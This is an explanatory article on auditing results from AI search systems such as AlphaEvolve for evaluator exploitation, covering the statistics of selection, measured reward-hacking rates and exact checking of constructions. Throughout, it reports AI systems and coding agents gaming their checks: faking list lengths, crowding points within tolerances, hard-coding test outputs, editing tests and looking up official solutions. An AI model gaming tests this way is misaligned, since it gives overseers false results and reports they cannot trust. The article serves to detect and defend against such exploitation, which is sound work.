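# How to check AI-discovered results for hidden exploitation of the evaluator

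## How machines search for results, and what it means to exploit an evaluator

AI systems now produce many of their results in mathematics, computer science and engineering by searching. A program proposes a large number of possible answers, called candidates, an evaluator scores them, and the next round of proposals builds on the candidates that scored highest. The evaluator is usually another program, but in some fields it is a proof checker, a laboratory instrument or another AI model. People rarely read more than a handful of the candidates, which they choose by score.

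A candidate may score highly because it is good, or because the evaluator contains a mistake or lacks a check that its designers took for granted. Evaluator exploitation means getting a high score, deliberately or not, through a gap between what the evaluator checks and what its designers intended. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this reward hacking. Telling a good candidate from an exploit takes evidence beyond the score, because both can score equally well.

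### One turn of the loop

For example, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches through computer programs. Every candidate is a program, even when the goal is a geometric figure or a set of numbers, which the program then has to produce. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), the user has to supply a plain-language statement of the problem, a starting program (typically a naive solution), and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve calls on every candidate and cannot modify.

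The *AlphaEvolve* white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of an evaluation function. The goal is to find the largest possible graph (a network of points and edges) with a certain property. The function runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks whether the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score.

In each turn of the loop, a controller program draws an earlier program from a database as the parent, along with a few others for inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code and scores. A large language model responds with an edit that specifies passages of the parent's code and their replacements. The controller applies the edit, the evaluator runs and scores the resulting child program, and the child goes into the database with its score. Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents, but the database also preserves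 some variety so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. To save computing time, the user can order the tests from easy to hard, so that a candidate that does badly on the easy tests never reaches the hard ones.

On mathematical problems, the evolving programs often search for an answer instead of writing one down. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, mostly in this "search mode". Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object that any earlier program has found, and its score is the score of the best object it reaches. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials, which give the search more chances to find an object that the evaluator misjudges. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math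 Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of the problems and matched it on 36.

AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it for hard optimization problems. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve run the same kind of loop.

### An evaluator for each kind of result

A construction is an explicit mathematical object whose existence proves a bound. For example, Novikov and colleagues report an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592. The evaluator for such a problem has to check distances and count spheres, and anyone with the coordinates can do the same. Checking is harder when a condition covers infinitely many points. If a function must be positive everywhere, a simple evaluator tests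 it on a finite grid, and Georgiev and colleagues list this kind of approximation among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found. Numerical evaluators also accept small violations, up to a set tolerance, which a search can also exploit.

An evaluator can check some algorithms exactly. A method for multiplying matrices corresponds to an algebraic identity, and AlphaEvolve found one that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The evaluator rounded every number in the method to the nearest integer or half-integer to rule out numerical error. A claimed speedup has no such identity to check, so the evaluator runs the program and times it, and a separate check must establish that the faster program still computes the right thing. AlphaEvolve made one version of FlashAttention, a widely used GPU kernel (a small program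 that runs one operation on a graphics processor), 32% faster. During the search, the system compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

For a formal proof, the evaluator is a proof assistant such as Lean, whose small core, the proof kernel, checks every step. Georgiev and colleagues combined AlphaEvolve with two systems that work on proofs, Deep Think and AlphaProof, to study Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, over finite number systems. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, Deep Think derived and proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, AlphaProof could not formalize the proof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand. More recently, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding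 faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, paired teams of AI agents with formal verification to improve quantum algorithms for modeling chemistry and fusion energy.

Laboratory and data findings have no exact checker. The evaluator is a measurement, a simulation, an error rate on some dataset or a grade from a language model, and each only approximates what the researchers care about. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that it cut certain errors in reading DNA by 30%, a figure that depends on which DNA the testers used. The 2025 system did not cover tasks that need manual experiments, but its developers used a simulation of Google's data centers to score rules for assigning jobs to machines. The winning rule beat the existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google put it into service, it recovered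 an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise have sat idle. Measurements taken in service agreed with the simulator, which is about the strongest confirmation a simulated score can get.

### Exploitation, and what it is not

One mathematician whom Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed described an exploit in which AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length." In Python, the language of the evaluation function, a program can define its own type of list and set the value that other code gets for its length. Suppose that an evaluator tests each point in a list and returns the list's length as the score. A candidate could submit ten valid points in a custom list whose length is set to one thousand. All ten points would pass, and the score would be one thousand. The candidate wouldn't need to alter the evaluation function, because the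 false length would be part of the data it submitted. An evaluator that counted the points as it tested them would return ten.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. The language model produced an edit that raised the score, and the loop kept it, as it would have kept a real improvement.

Searches exploited their evaluators long before language models wrote the code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for their average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, had to fix a sorting program under tests that checked whether the output was in order. Its repair always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.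 In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all its rivals got perfect scores. These older searches made their changes largely at random, whereas FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, got its changes from a language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch drew about a million samples and found a cap set (a set of grid points with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any found before. The paper describes the evaluator as a guard against the model's confabulations, and it works well for cap sets because a program can check every line. But FunSearch evolved one short function at a time, while AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files, and a model that is good at Python can write a custom list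 that random changes would hardly ever produce.

Unlike fraud, exploitation can happen without anyone knowing that the claim is false. A researcher who discovers the exploit and publishes anyway has committed fraud. Exploitation is closer to honest error, since it often starts from an ordinary bug in the evaluation code. Such a bug may do no harm when a person produces a single result by hand, but a search keeps whatever scores well, including candidates whose scores the bug has raised.

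Luck matters only for some results. A sphere packing found by chance is still valid. A running time that was low because of noise in one measurement will probably be higher when measured again. Repeating the test does not expose the custom list, because it scores one thousand on every run.

Overfitting, where a program suits its test cases better than the task, is a less clear case of exploitation. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems that resemble AlphaEvolve. They rescored the best programs from the runs on programming-contest problems, using private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private score fell by 1,610 rating points, whereas OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on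 the private tests. Overfitted programs need not contain any trick, but they still count as a mild form of exploitation in the sense used here, because their scores come from a gap between the cases that the evaluator tests and the cases that its designers had in mind.

### What eleven mathematicians reported

Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 11 outside mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The participants were faculty and senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe. They chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and launched more than 2,300 experiments. The team logged the experiments, collected messages from a shared discussion channel, and interviewed participants after three or four weeks of use.

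Reward hacks were common. One user said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating," and another complaint in the interviews was that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes." Participants got used to running a short exploratory experiment, watching how the score changed, and restarting with a modified setup. Some fixes added scores as cross-checks, such as the best result among candidates with no violations.

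As a safeguard, the interface had a test stage before launch, where users could run their code and evaluation function and look at the resulting scores and pictures. A critique agent also examined the setup at this stage. The agent was a language model prompted with descriptions of patterns that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen lead to reward hacks. Bäuerle and colleagues judge it effective at identifying the common hacks before a search began, but they also report that hacks still commonly emerged once the search was running. This is roughly what one would expect, because a list of known patterns helps with the mistakes that earlier users made, and a search over tens of thousands of programs can find others.

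The study gives no count of hacks caught or missed, so it supports the word "common" but not a rate. It also acknowledges that evidence for the effectiveness of its tools is limited. The participants had unusual advantages, with no strict limits on computing and the chance to question the system's builders directly. A user without that help would probably notice fewer hacks, though the study did not test this.

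### How an exploit stays hidden

These mathematicians were looking for hacks, but an exploit can still get past people who are looking, largely because of how they work with such systems. A run may generate many tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and the participants mostly did not read them. They judged progress from the score chart, the objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects. A picture would show ten points that count as a thousand, but not a function that dips below zero between two grid points.

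The user may not know the evaluator well either. In the study, an AI assistant drafted the evaluator from the user's description of the problem, and some participants said they were glad not to write the code. A user who hasn't written the evaluator will have trouble saying what it leaves unchecked.

A hack also looks like the success everyone hoped for. Lehman and colleagues describe how a researcher named Krcah evolved creatures to jump, scoring them by the height of the block that had started out lowest. Some very tall creatures improved on earlier scores almost tenfold. He discovered the problem only when he watched them move. They were toppling over head first and swinging the foot into the air instead of jumping. Running the evaluator again would not have revealed this, because it would have returned the same score.

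Sometimes researchers can understand a candidate well enough to stop relying on its score. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for pairs of permutations that scored high on a measure of complexity. According to Quanta Magazine, the search returned about 50 lines of code, and Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of items was a power of two. By analyzing those five lines, the group found a family of high-dimensional cubes that they had not asked for and that no one had noticed before. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode are seldom so readable. When a program is not readable, checking has to start from the object it found.

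## Why a search finds the evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator that wrongly accepts one candidate in ten thousand is good enough for a person who submits a single answer. But a search may submit ten thousand candidates and report only the one with the highest score. Two simple models show how this selection affects the results. One covers candidates that benefit from a definite gap in the evaluator, and the other covers random noise in the scores.

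### When real improvements are rarer than errors

Suppose a share g of all candidates truly beats the existing record, and a share e only appears to because the evaluator overrates them. The evaluator accepts both groups, so the chance that an accepted candidate is genuine is g/(g + e). If g is 1 in 100,000 and e is 1 in 10,000, the evaluator is right about 99.99% of the candidates. But a million candidates will include about 10 real improvements and 100 false ones, so an accepted candidate has only a 10 in 110 chance of being genuine, or about 9%.

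On an easier problem, where one candidate in a hundred was a real improvement, 99% of the candidates accepted by the same evaluator would be genuine. Beating an old record on a well-studied problem is the hard case because g is tiny there, while e may not be.

The more attempts a success took, therefore, the more likely it is to be the evaluator's mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) works this out for language models that answer mathematics problems. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong is roughly the evaluator's rate of accepting wrong answers, divided by the share of all answers that it accepts. If the evaluator accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, and the model takes about 100 attempts per accepted answer, about 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model takes 500 attempts, half of them are. Human experts re-marked a sample of accepted answers and found that the share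 of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts. Readers can apply this reasoning only if the researchers logged the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

The formula treats candidates as independent draws, so it understates the problem in systems like AlphaEvolve, where a single exploit can become the parent of many later candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 600 logged runs of such systems. In the worst run on one task, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates received its score, so selection had raised e above one in three, whatever its value at the start.

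### The best of many noisy scores

In the second model, the evaluator's only flaw is ordinary noise. Suppose N candidates are equally good, and each score is the true value plus a normally distributed random error. The average score is accurate, but the search reports the highest score, which belongs to the candidate with the largest error in its favor. For N = 10,000, the largest error is about 3.85 standard deviations on average. If measured running times have a standard deviation of 2%, the winning program will look about 7.7% faster than the others, although it is no faster. Real timing noise is seldom exactly normal, so this figure is a rough estimate. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

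Candidates usually do differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. With independent errors, the winner's score overstates its true value by

(1 − r) × σ × κ

on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, r is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected largest of N standard normal values (3.85 for N = 10,000). Suppose the programs' true speeds also vary by 2%. Then r is one half, σ is 2.8%, and the winner appears to lead the average by 10.9%. Half of that lead is real, and the other half, about 5.4 points, disappears on an independent measurement.

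Hu and Tang also ran the experiment, using small language models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics. In each round the loop compared four rewrites with the current instruction on a fixed set of test items, and kept the best one if it scored higher. When the set had 16 items, the final score exceeded the accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items the excess was 1 to 5 points. In a later test with a newer model, the loop started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but all of this gain was luck, because accuracy on the separate items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

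This kind of luck is harder to remove than timing noise. It comes from which items are in the set, so rerunning the winner on the same 16 items would give much the same score. A fair estimate needs new items. A lucky winner may also slow later progress, since every new candidate has to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang's data fit that explanation, though their experiments did not isolate it.

### More computing with the same evaluator

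In the first model, a search with 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one false improvement and about a 10% chance of finding a real one. With 100,000 candidates, a false improvement is almost certain and the chance of a real one rises to 63%. The larger search is more useful to someone who can tell the two apart, but without that ability, an accepted candidate is still only 9% likely to be real.

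*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives this ceiling for a system that picks one accepted answer at random. The system's chance of success is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts push the first factor toward one but don't change the second.

In practice the second factor probably falls, because the search finds the easy improvements early, and after that g shrinks while e stays the same or grows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar pattern across programming tasks of mixed difficulty. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the programs accepted later came mostly from hard tasks, where false passes were more common. When the study assigned a penalty to each false pass, extra attempts soon did more harm than good, and with a high enough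 penalty the best number of attempts was zero.

A search also picks the candidate with the highest score, which is more likely to exploit a mistake in the evaluator than one picked at random from the accepted candidates. The problem limits how high a real improvement can score, but a false improvement may have no such limit. For example, a program that can report the wrong length for a list can score a million points as easily as a thousand.

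The largest error from noise grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. Its expected size is 2.5 standard deviations for 100 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million, so 2% timing noise produces false gains of 5%, 7.7% and 9.7%. Averaging repeated measurements offsets this increase but does not help against an exploit. A search that goes from 10,000 candidates to a million needs only about 60% more timings of each candidate to keep the false gain from noise at the same size.

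Neither problem arises with an exact evaluator that checks everything being claimed. Then e = 0, the formula gives g/(g + 0) = 1, and every accepted candidate is genuine, however many the search has tried. The only drawback of more computing is therefore the expense. FunSearch's evaluator for cap sets was close to this ideal.

### Measured rates in searches

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from Weco AI at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured exploitation (reprinted in full in *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Each task had one evaluator that the agents could see and another that they could not. On 43 tasks, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel. The visible score was the kernel's speedup on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole neural network with the new kernel. On 10 programming-contest tasks, the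 visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

Three frontier models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) worked on the tasks for 100 steps at a time in five configurations: a plain search, and four that sometimes made the model review its own progress for signs of exploitation. The study counted a result as reward hacking when the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. By this measure, the agents hacked 73.8% of the GPU kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the contest ones. The gap between visible and hidden success rates on the GPU kernel tasks grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100, as one would expect if most of the real gains come early. Self-review was unreliable, since the setting that reduced hacking most on GPU kernels, from 78.5% to 59.1%, increased it on contest tasks from 44.1% to 64.8%.

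These rates cover more than tricks. Some of the GPU kernels switched off part of the training computation or worked only for a narrow range of input sizes. But the study's definition of hacking would also include a kernel that is faster but makes no measurable difference to training because its operation takes up little of the total time. The 73.8% is best read as the share of optimizations whose visible gain did not carry over to realistic use.

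*SpecBench* describes a search for a C compiler that ended up selecting an exploit. One candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead selected a later candidate, a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs of the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues inspected other programs by hand, they found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked individually but failed in combination.

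Oved and colleagues measured how often the best program from an evolutionary search run had really done its task. They did 600 runs with GPT-5 mini, 120 on each of five tasks, using three search methods.

| Task | What the evaluator wrongly accepted | Runs whose best program was such a case |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | a schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
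| Planning data broadcasts | a plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data broadcasts | a plan that misreported its price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | a server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles | nothing | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | nothing | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks check the submitted object itself, which makes them practical examples of e = 0. In the first row, only 2.5% of runs ended in an exploit, but that was enough to distort the main result. One method's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best from independent sampling before the audit, but only 1.02 times as high after it. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, researchers who report the best of 40 runs have a 64% chance of choosing from a set that contains at least one exploit.

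### Rates for single attempts and for training

Several studies measure what models do in a single attempt at a task, rather than in a search. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could write the expected answers into its program, read them from the test file or edit the tests. The study withheld up to 30% of the tests, flagged edits to test files, had language models judge the solutions and reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

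Outright exploitation was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, while Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did so but altered a test file once. Claude Code also submitted partial shortcuts on 20.7% of the problems, such as printing zero for every large input. Gabor and colleagues classed these as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several correct answers. The agents hard-coded answers on four, three and two of these nine. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the increase fits the first model, in which g is close to zero when honest work almost never passes, and most of what passes is false.

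Reinforcement learning puts similar pressure on an evaluator, because the score changes the model itself. Usually nobody can compute the true score for comparison, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where it can be computed. A model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that determined the decision. The policy covered only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could list every smallest set of features sufficient for each decision. The team then trained models against this exact evaluator and against seven kinds of flawed ones.

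One flawed evaluator checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so a model could always pass by citing nearly every feature. After 150 training steps, the score from this evaluator had reached 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A typical explanation from late in training cited eight features when three decided the case. Training with the exact evaluator instead raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

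Some flaws did no harm. An evaluator that lacked one of the policy's rules gave wrong scores but still ranked most answers correctly, and models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact evaluator. For the same amount of misranking, evaluators that scored answers too high did more damage than those that scored them too low. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model family. The evaluator that checked only sufficiency did damage in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally. The models had only about four billion parameters, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

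### Newer models

Exploitation rates for 2026 models vary enormously. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. Language-model judges read the full record of each attempt for evidence of deliberate exploitation. The share they flagged is almost a direct measurement of e/(g + e), the share of accepted results that are false.

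On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software projects, the judges found violations on 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates then dropped to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. In most violations, the agent looked up the official repair, which was still in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better-behaved models, because the groups of runs differed in their access to the history and the internet. The earlier rise suggests that e depends on the model as well as the evaluator, so a test that was adequate for last year's candidates may no longer be adequate.

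*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 coding tasks, three times each, and found exploitation attempts on 18 of the tasks. The other two were among those where scores varied least from run to run. More models tended to attempt exploitation on tasks at the edge of what they could solve, which is a concern for discovery, where every problem is at that edge. The study's conclusion that recent Claude models have resolved the earlier reports of reward hacking seems too strong. It rests on Claude Opus 4.8, and Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the code-editor company Cursor in which the same model, at its highest setting, looked up the published solution in 57% of 731 attempts.

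### Searches that exploit nothing, and exploits that help

Many searches never exploit the evaluator. Even with the faulty scheduling evaluator, 117 of the 120 runs that Oved and colleagues checked ended in a program that did not exploit the fault. When they switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs that they checked placed every transaction. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, flagged no reward hacking in the official submissions of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. It attributes this partly to careful design of the prompts and tasks.

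Selection can even reduce exploitation if it uses scores that the candidates cannot see. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite the code of a research agent for eight days and kept the versions that did best on hidden evaluations. They then tested the agents on GPU kernel tasks not used in the selection. The first agent's gains were false in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the last agent's in 12 (32%). The last agent also contained a patch for a faulty scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The patch was a repair, but researchers would still need to read it, because a search that can change its scoring script can also break it.

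Noticing an exploit is useful because it shows what the evaluator fails to check. Luo and colleagues describe earlier work in which one AI system attacked the evaluators of a GPU kernel benchmark while another repaired them, until the attacks' success rate fell from 62% to zero. In the example with g = 1 in 100,000, repairs that cut e from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would raise the chance that an accepted candidate is genuine from 9% to 91%.

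It is harder to confirm that e has fallen that far. In one of Luo and colleagues' repairs, the first patch blocked the command that would have revealed the official solution, but a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the system, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they removed the copy, none of four further attempts reached the protected material. Four attempts are far too few to rule out a gap that one candidate in 10,000 would find. Even a test of 10,000 independent candidates would miss such a gap 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that e is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent candidates without a single false acceptance, each checked by some means other than the evaluator.

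## Checking constructions and numerical bounds

Testing an evaluator well enough to trust it on every candidate takes tens of thousands of cases. A reader who only wants to know whether one construction is valid can check it directly, without the evaluator. The construction is then its own certificate, a term for data published with a result that lets anyone check it without repeating the search.

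One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve has a certificate that a reader can check by hand. It concerns a constant, already known to lie between 1.14465 and 4/3, that measures how many more differences than sums two sets of whole numbers can have. Take any finite set of non-negative whole numbers that includes zero. Let S be the number of distinct sums of two members, D the number of distinct differences, and m the largest member. A theorem guarantees that the constant is at least

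1 + log(D/S) / log(2m + 1).

The set {0, 1, 3} has six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6) and seven differences (−3 to 3), which gives a bound of about 1.079. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that gives 1.1479, and later one of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584. A laptop can check the larger set by going through about 1.5 billion pairs, and the arithmetic uses only whole numbers until the final logarithms.

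Most constructions are harder to check because the evaluator has to allow a tolerance or test only some of the infinitely many points where a condition must hold.

### Tolerance

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Two distances that are equal in theory often differ in the last digit when a program computes them. Evaluators therefore have a tolerance, because a test for exact equality would reject correct answers.

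The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Terence Tao (2025) describes in a blog post how he and his three coauthors asked AlphaEvolve for such a polygon. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve "promptly placed many of the points in virtually the same location".

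This works because two points that are very close together can be almost equally far from a vertex. Suppose one point lies exactly one unit from the vertex, and a second lies a millionth of a unit to the side of the first. By Pythagoras's theorem, the second distance is √(1 + 10⁻¹²), which exceeds the first by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. An evaluator with a tolerance of 10⁻¹² would treat the two distances as equal. A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because the search can move the points closer together. At a spacing of 10⁻⁸, floating point rounds both distances to exactly 1, so even an evaluator with a tolerance of zero would accept them.

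Georgiev and colleagues fixed the score by scaling each polygon so that its two most distant vertices are one unit apart, then dividing the mismatch among the four distances by the square of the shortest side. In the calculation above, the mismatch is half the square of the spacing, so the ratio is always one half and crowding the points together no longer improves the score. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at an equal distance, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex has four. Whether any such polygon exists is an open problem, which the original evaluator would have marked as solved.

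The team took similar precautions elsewhere. One problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of the same radius can all touch one another. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. The evaluator therefore counted contacts only inside a cube with sides of length 100. In a problem about points that form convex polygons, it rejected any set with two points too close together or three points almost in a line. These rules can also exclude valid solutions, so a failed search is slightly weaker evidence that no solution exists.

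### Conditions at infinitely many points

Suppose a function must be positive between 0 and 1, and an evaluator tests it at 1,001 points spaced 0.001 apart. A limit on the function's slope can rule out a dip below zero between these points. Every point in the range is within 0.0005 of a tested point, so if the slope stays between -10 and 10, the function can't fall by more than 0.005 from its value at the nearest tested point. If it is above 0.005 at every tested point, it must be positive throughout the range. The limit on the slope has to be proved, because an estimate from more samples could miss a steeper slope between them.

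Another solution is to restrict the candidates to ones that a finite test can check completely. In one problem, the score depends on the maximum of a function's convolution with itself (an integral that multiplies the function by a shifted, reversed copy of itself). If the function is constant on intervals of equal width, the convolution consists of straight segments, so its maximum must occur where two segments meet, and it is enough to check those points.

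Georgiev and colleagues discovered one exploit of this kind because they already knew the right answer. The problem is to find how few triangles a large graph can have, given its edge density (the share of pairs of points that an edge connects). Alexander Razborov had proved the exact answer, a curve that gives the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. AlphaEvolve had to approximate this curve by submitting 100 graphs, each plotted as one point on a chart. The evaluator connected neighboring points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

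AlphaEvolve's area was soon smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible. The true curve bulges upward between certain points, and AlphaEvolve had placed its graphs so that the straight lines between them cut off as much of the bulges as possible. At an edge density of 0.6, for example, Razborov's formula gives a triangle density of at least 0.1415, but a straight line between the curve's points at 1/2 and 2/3 gives only 0.1333.

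The repair uses the fact that when the edge density rises, the lowest possible triangle density never falls, and it rises by at most three times as much. Each submitted graph therefore limits how high the true curve can be on either side of it. The repaired evaluator scored the area under these worst-case limits, and AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. On an unsolved problem, the impossible score would have looked like a new record. It is therefore worth running an evaluator on a solved version of a problem first, where any score better than the proven optimum reveals a mistake.

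The moving-sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide while staying inside the corridor at every moment. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a sequence of positions. The evaluator started with a shape that filled the corridor and cut away every part that left the corridor along the path. If it checked only the listed positions, part of the shape could pass through a wall while moving from one position to the next, which Tao calls "clipping".

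The team prevented this by counting only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor at all times. Proving this requires a limit on how far a point can travel in one step. For example, if a step slides the sofa by 0.001 and turns it by 0.001 radians, a point within two units of the pivot moves by at most 0.003. A point that starts the step more than 0.003 away from every wall can't reach one before the step ends.

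With this stricter evaluator, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the area of Gerver's sofa, which Jineon Baek recently proved to be the largest possible. The team also tried a three-dimensional version, in which a solid object must get around two corners that turn in different directions. They divided the object into small cells, smoothed the path into very small steps, and counted the cells that never left the corridor. They avoided standard software for intersecting solid shapes because its errors accumulated and it often failed after thousands of intersections. This method gave a rigorous lower bound of 1.81 on the best object's volume, which the team estimates to be 1.84. By the team's estimates, the two earlier candidates have volumes of 1.7391 and 1.7699, both below that lower bound.

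### Auditing a packing of 26 circles

A common test for AI search systems is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best result before AlphaEvolve was 2.634.

An auditor first needs the packing's 26 centers and 26 radii at full precision, because rounded coordinates describe a slightly different packing. A picture or a reported sum is not enough.

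The next step is to write a new checker from the problem statement, because reusing the search's evaluator would carry over its mistakes. For example, *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) reports several typos in the evaluator that AlphaEvolve's developers supplied for the third autocorrelation inequality. The typos changed the optimization problem, so results from the corrected evaluator are not directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

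For the circles, the checker has to confirm that each radius is positive, that each circle stays within the four sides of the square, and that no two circles overlap. Two circles with centers (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and radii r₁ and r₂ do not overlap if

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)².

This makes 104 conditions for the sides and 325 for the pairs. Squaring both sides of the distance condition removes the square root, so the whole check needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Every floating-point number is exactly equal to a fraction, so the checker can convert the coordinates to fractions and test each condition exactly, without rounding or a tolerance. Python has a built-in type for this.

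Fractions alone can't handle square roots, logarithms or sines. The auditor can work with these using interval arithmetic, which stores each number as a lower and an upper limit. For example, the square root of 2 becomes the interval from 1.41421 to 1.41422. Every operation rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value stays between them. A condition passes only if it holds for the least favorable values in the intervals. If the intervals are too wide to show whether the condition holds, the auditor repeats the calculation with more digits.

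Finally, the auditor has to compare the packing with the previous record under the same rule. Published comparisons don't always do this. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) ran their main search with a checking script from OpenEvolve that allowed violations of up to 10⁻⁶. Wang and colleagues used the same tolerance, while AlphaEvolve's checker allowed no violations.

| Packing | Tolerance | Sum of radii |
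|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | none | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, as found | 10⁻⁶ | 2.635983099 |
| ShinkaEvolve, after reducing each radius by 10⁻⁸ | none | 2.635982839 |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run with AlphaEvolve's checker | none | 2.635977709 |
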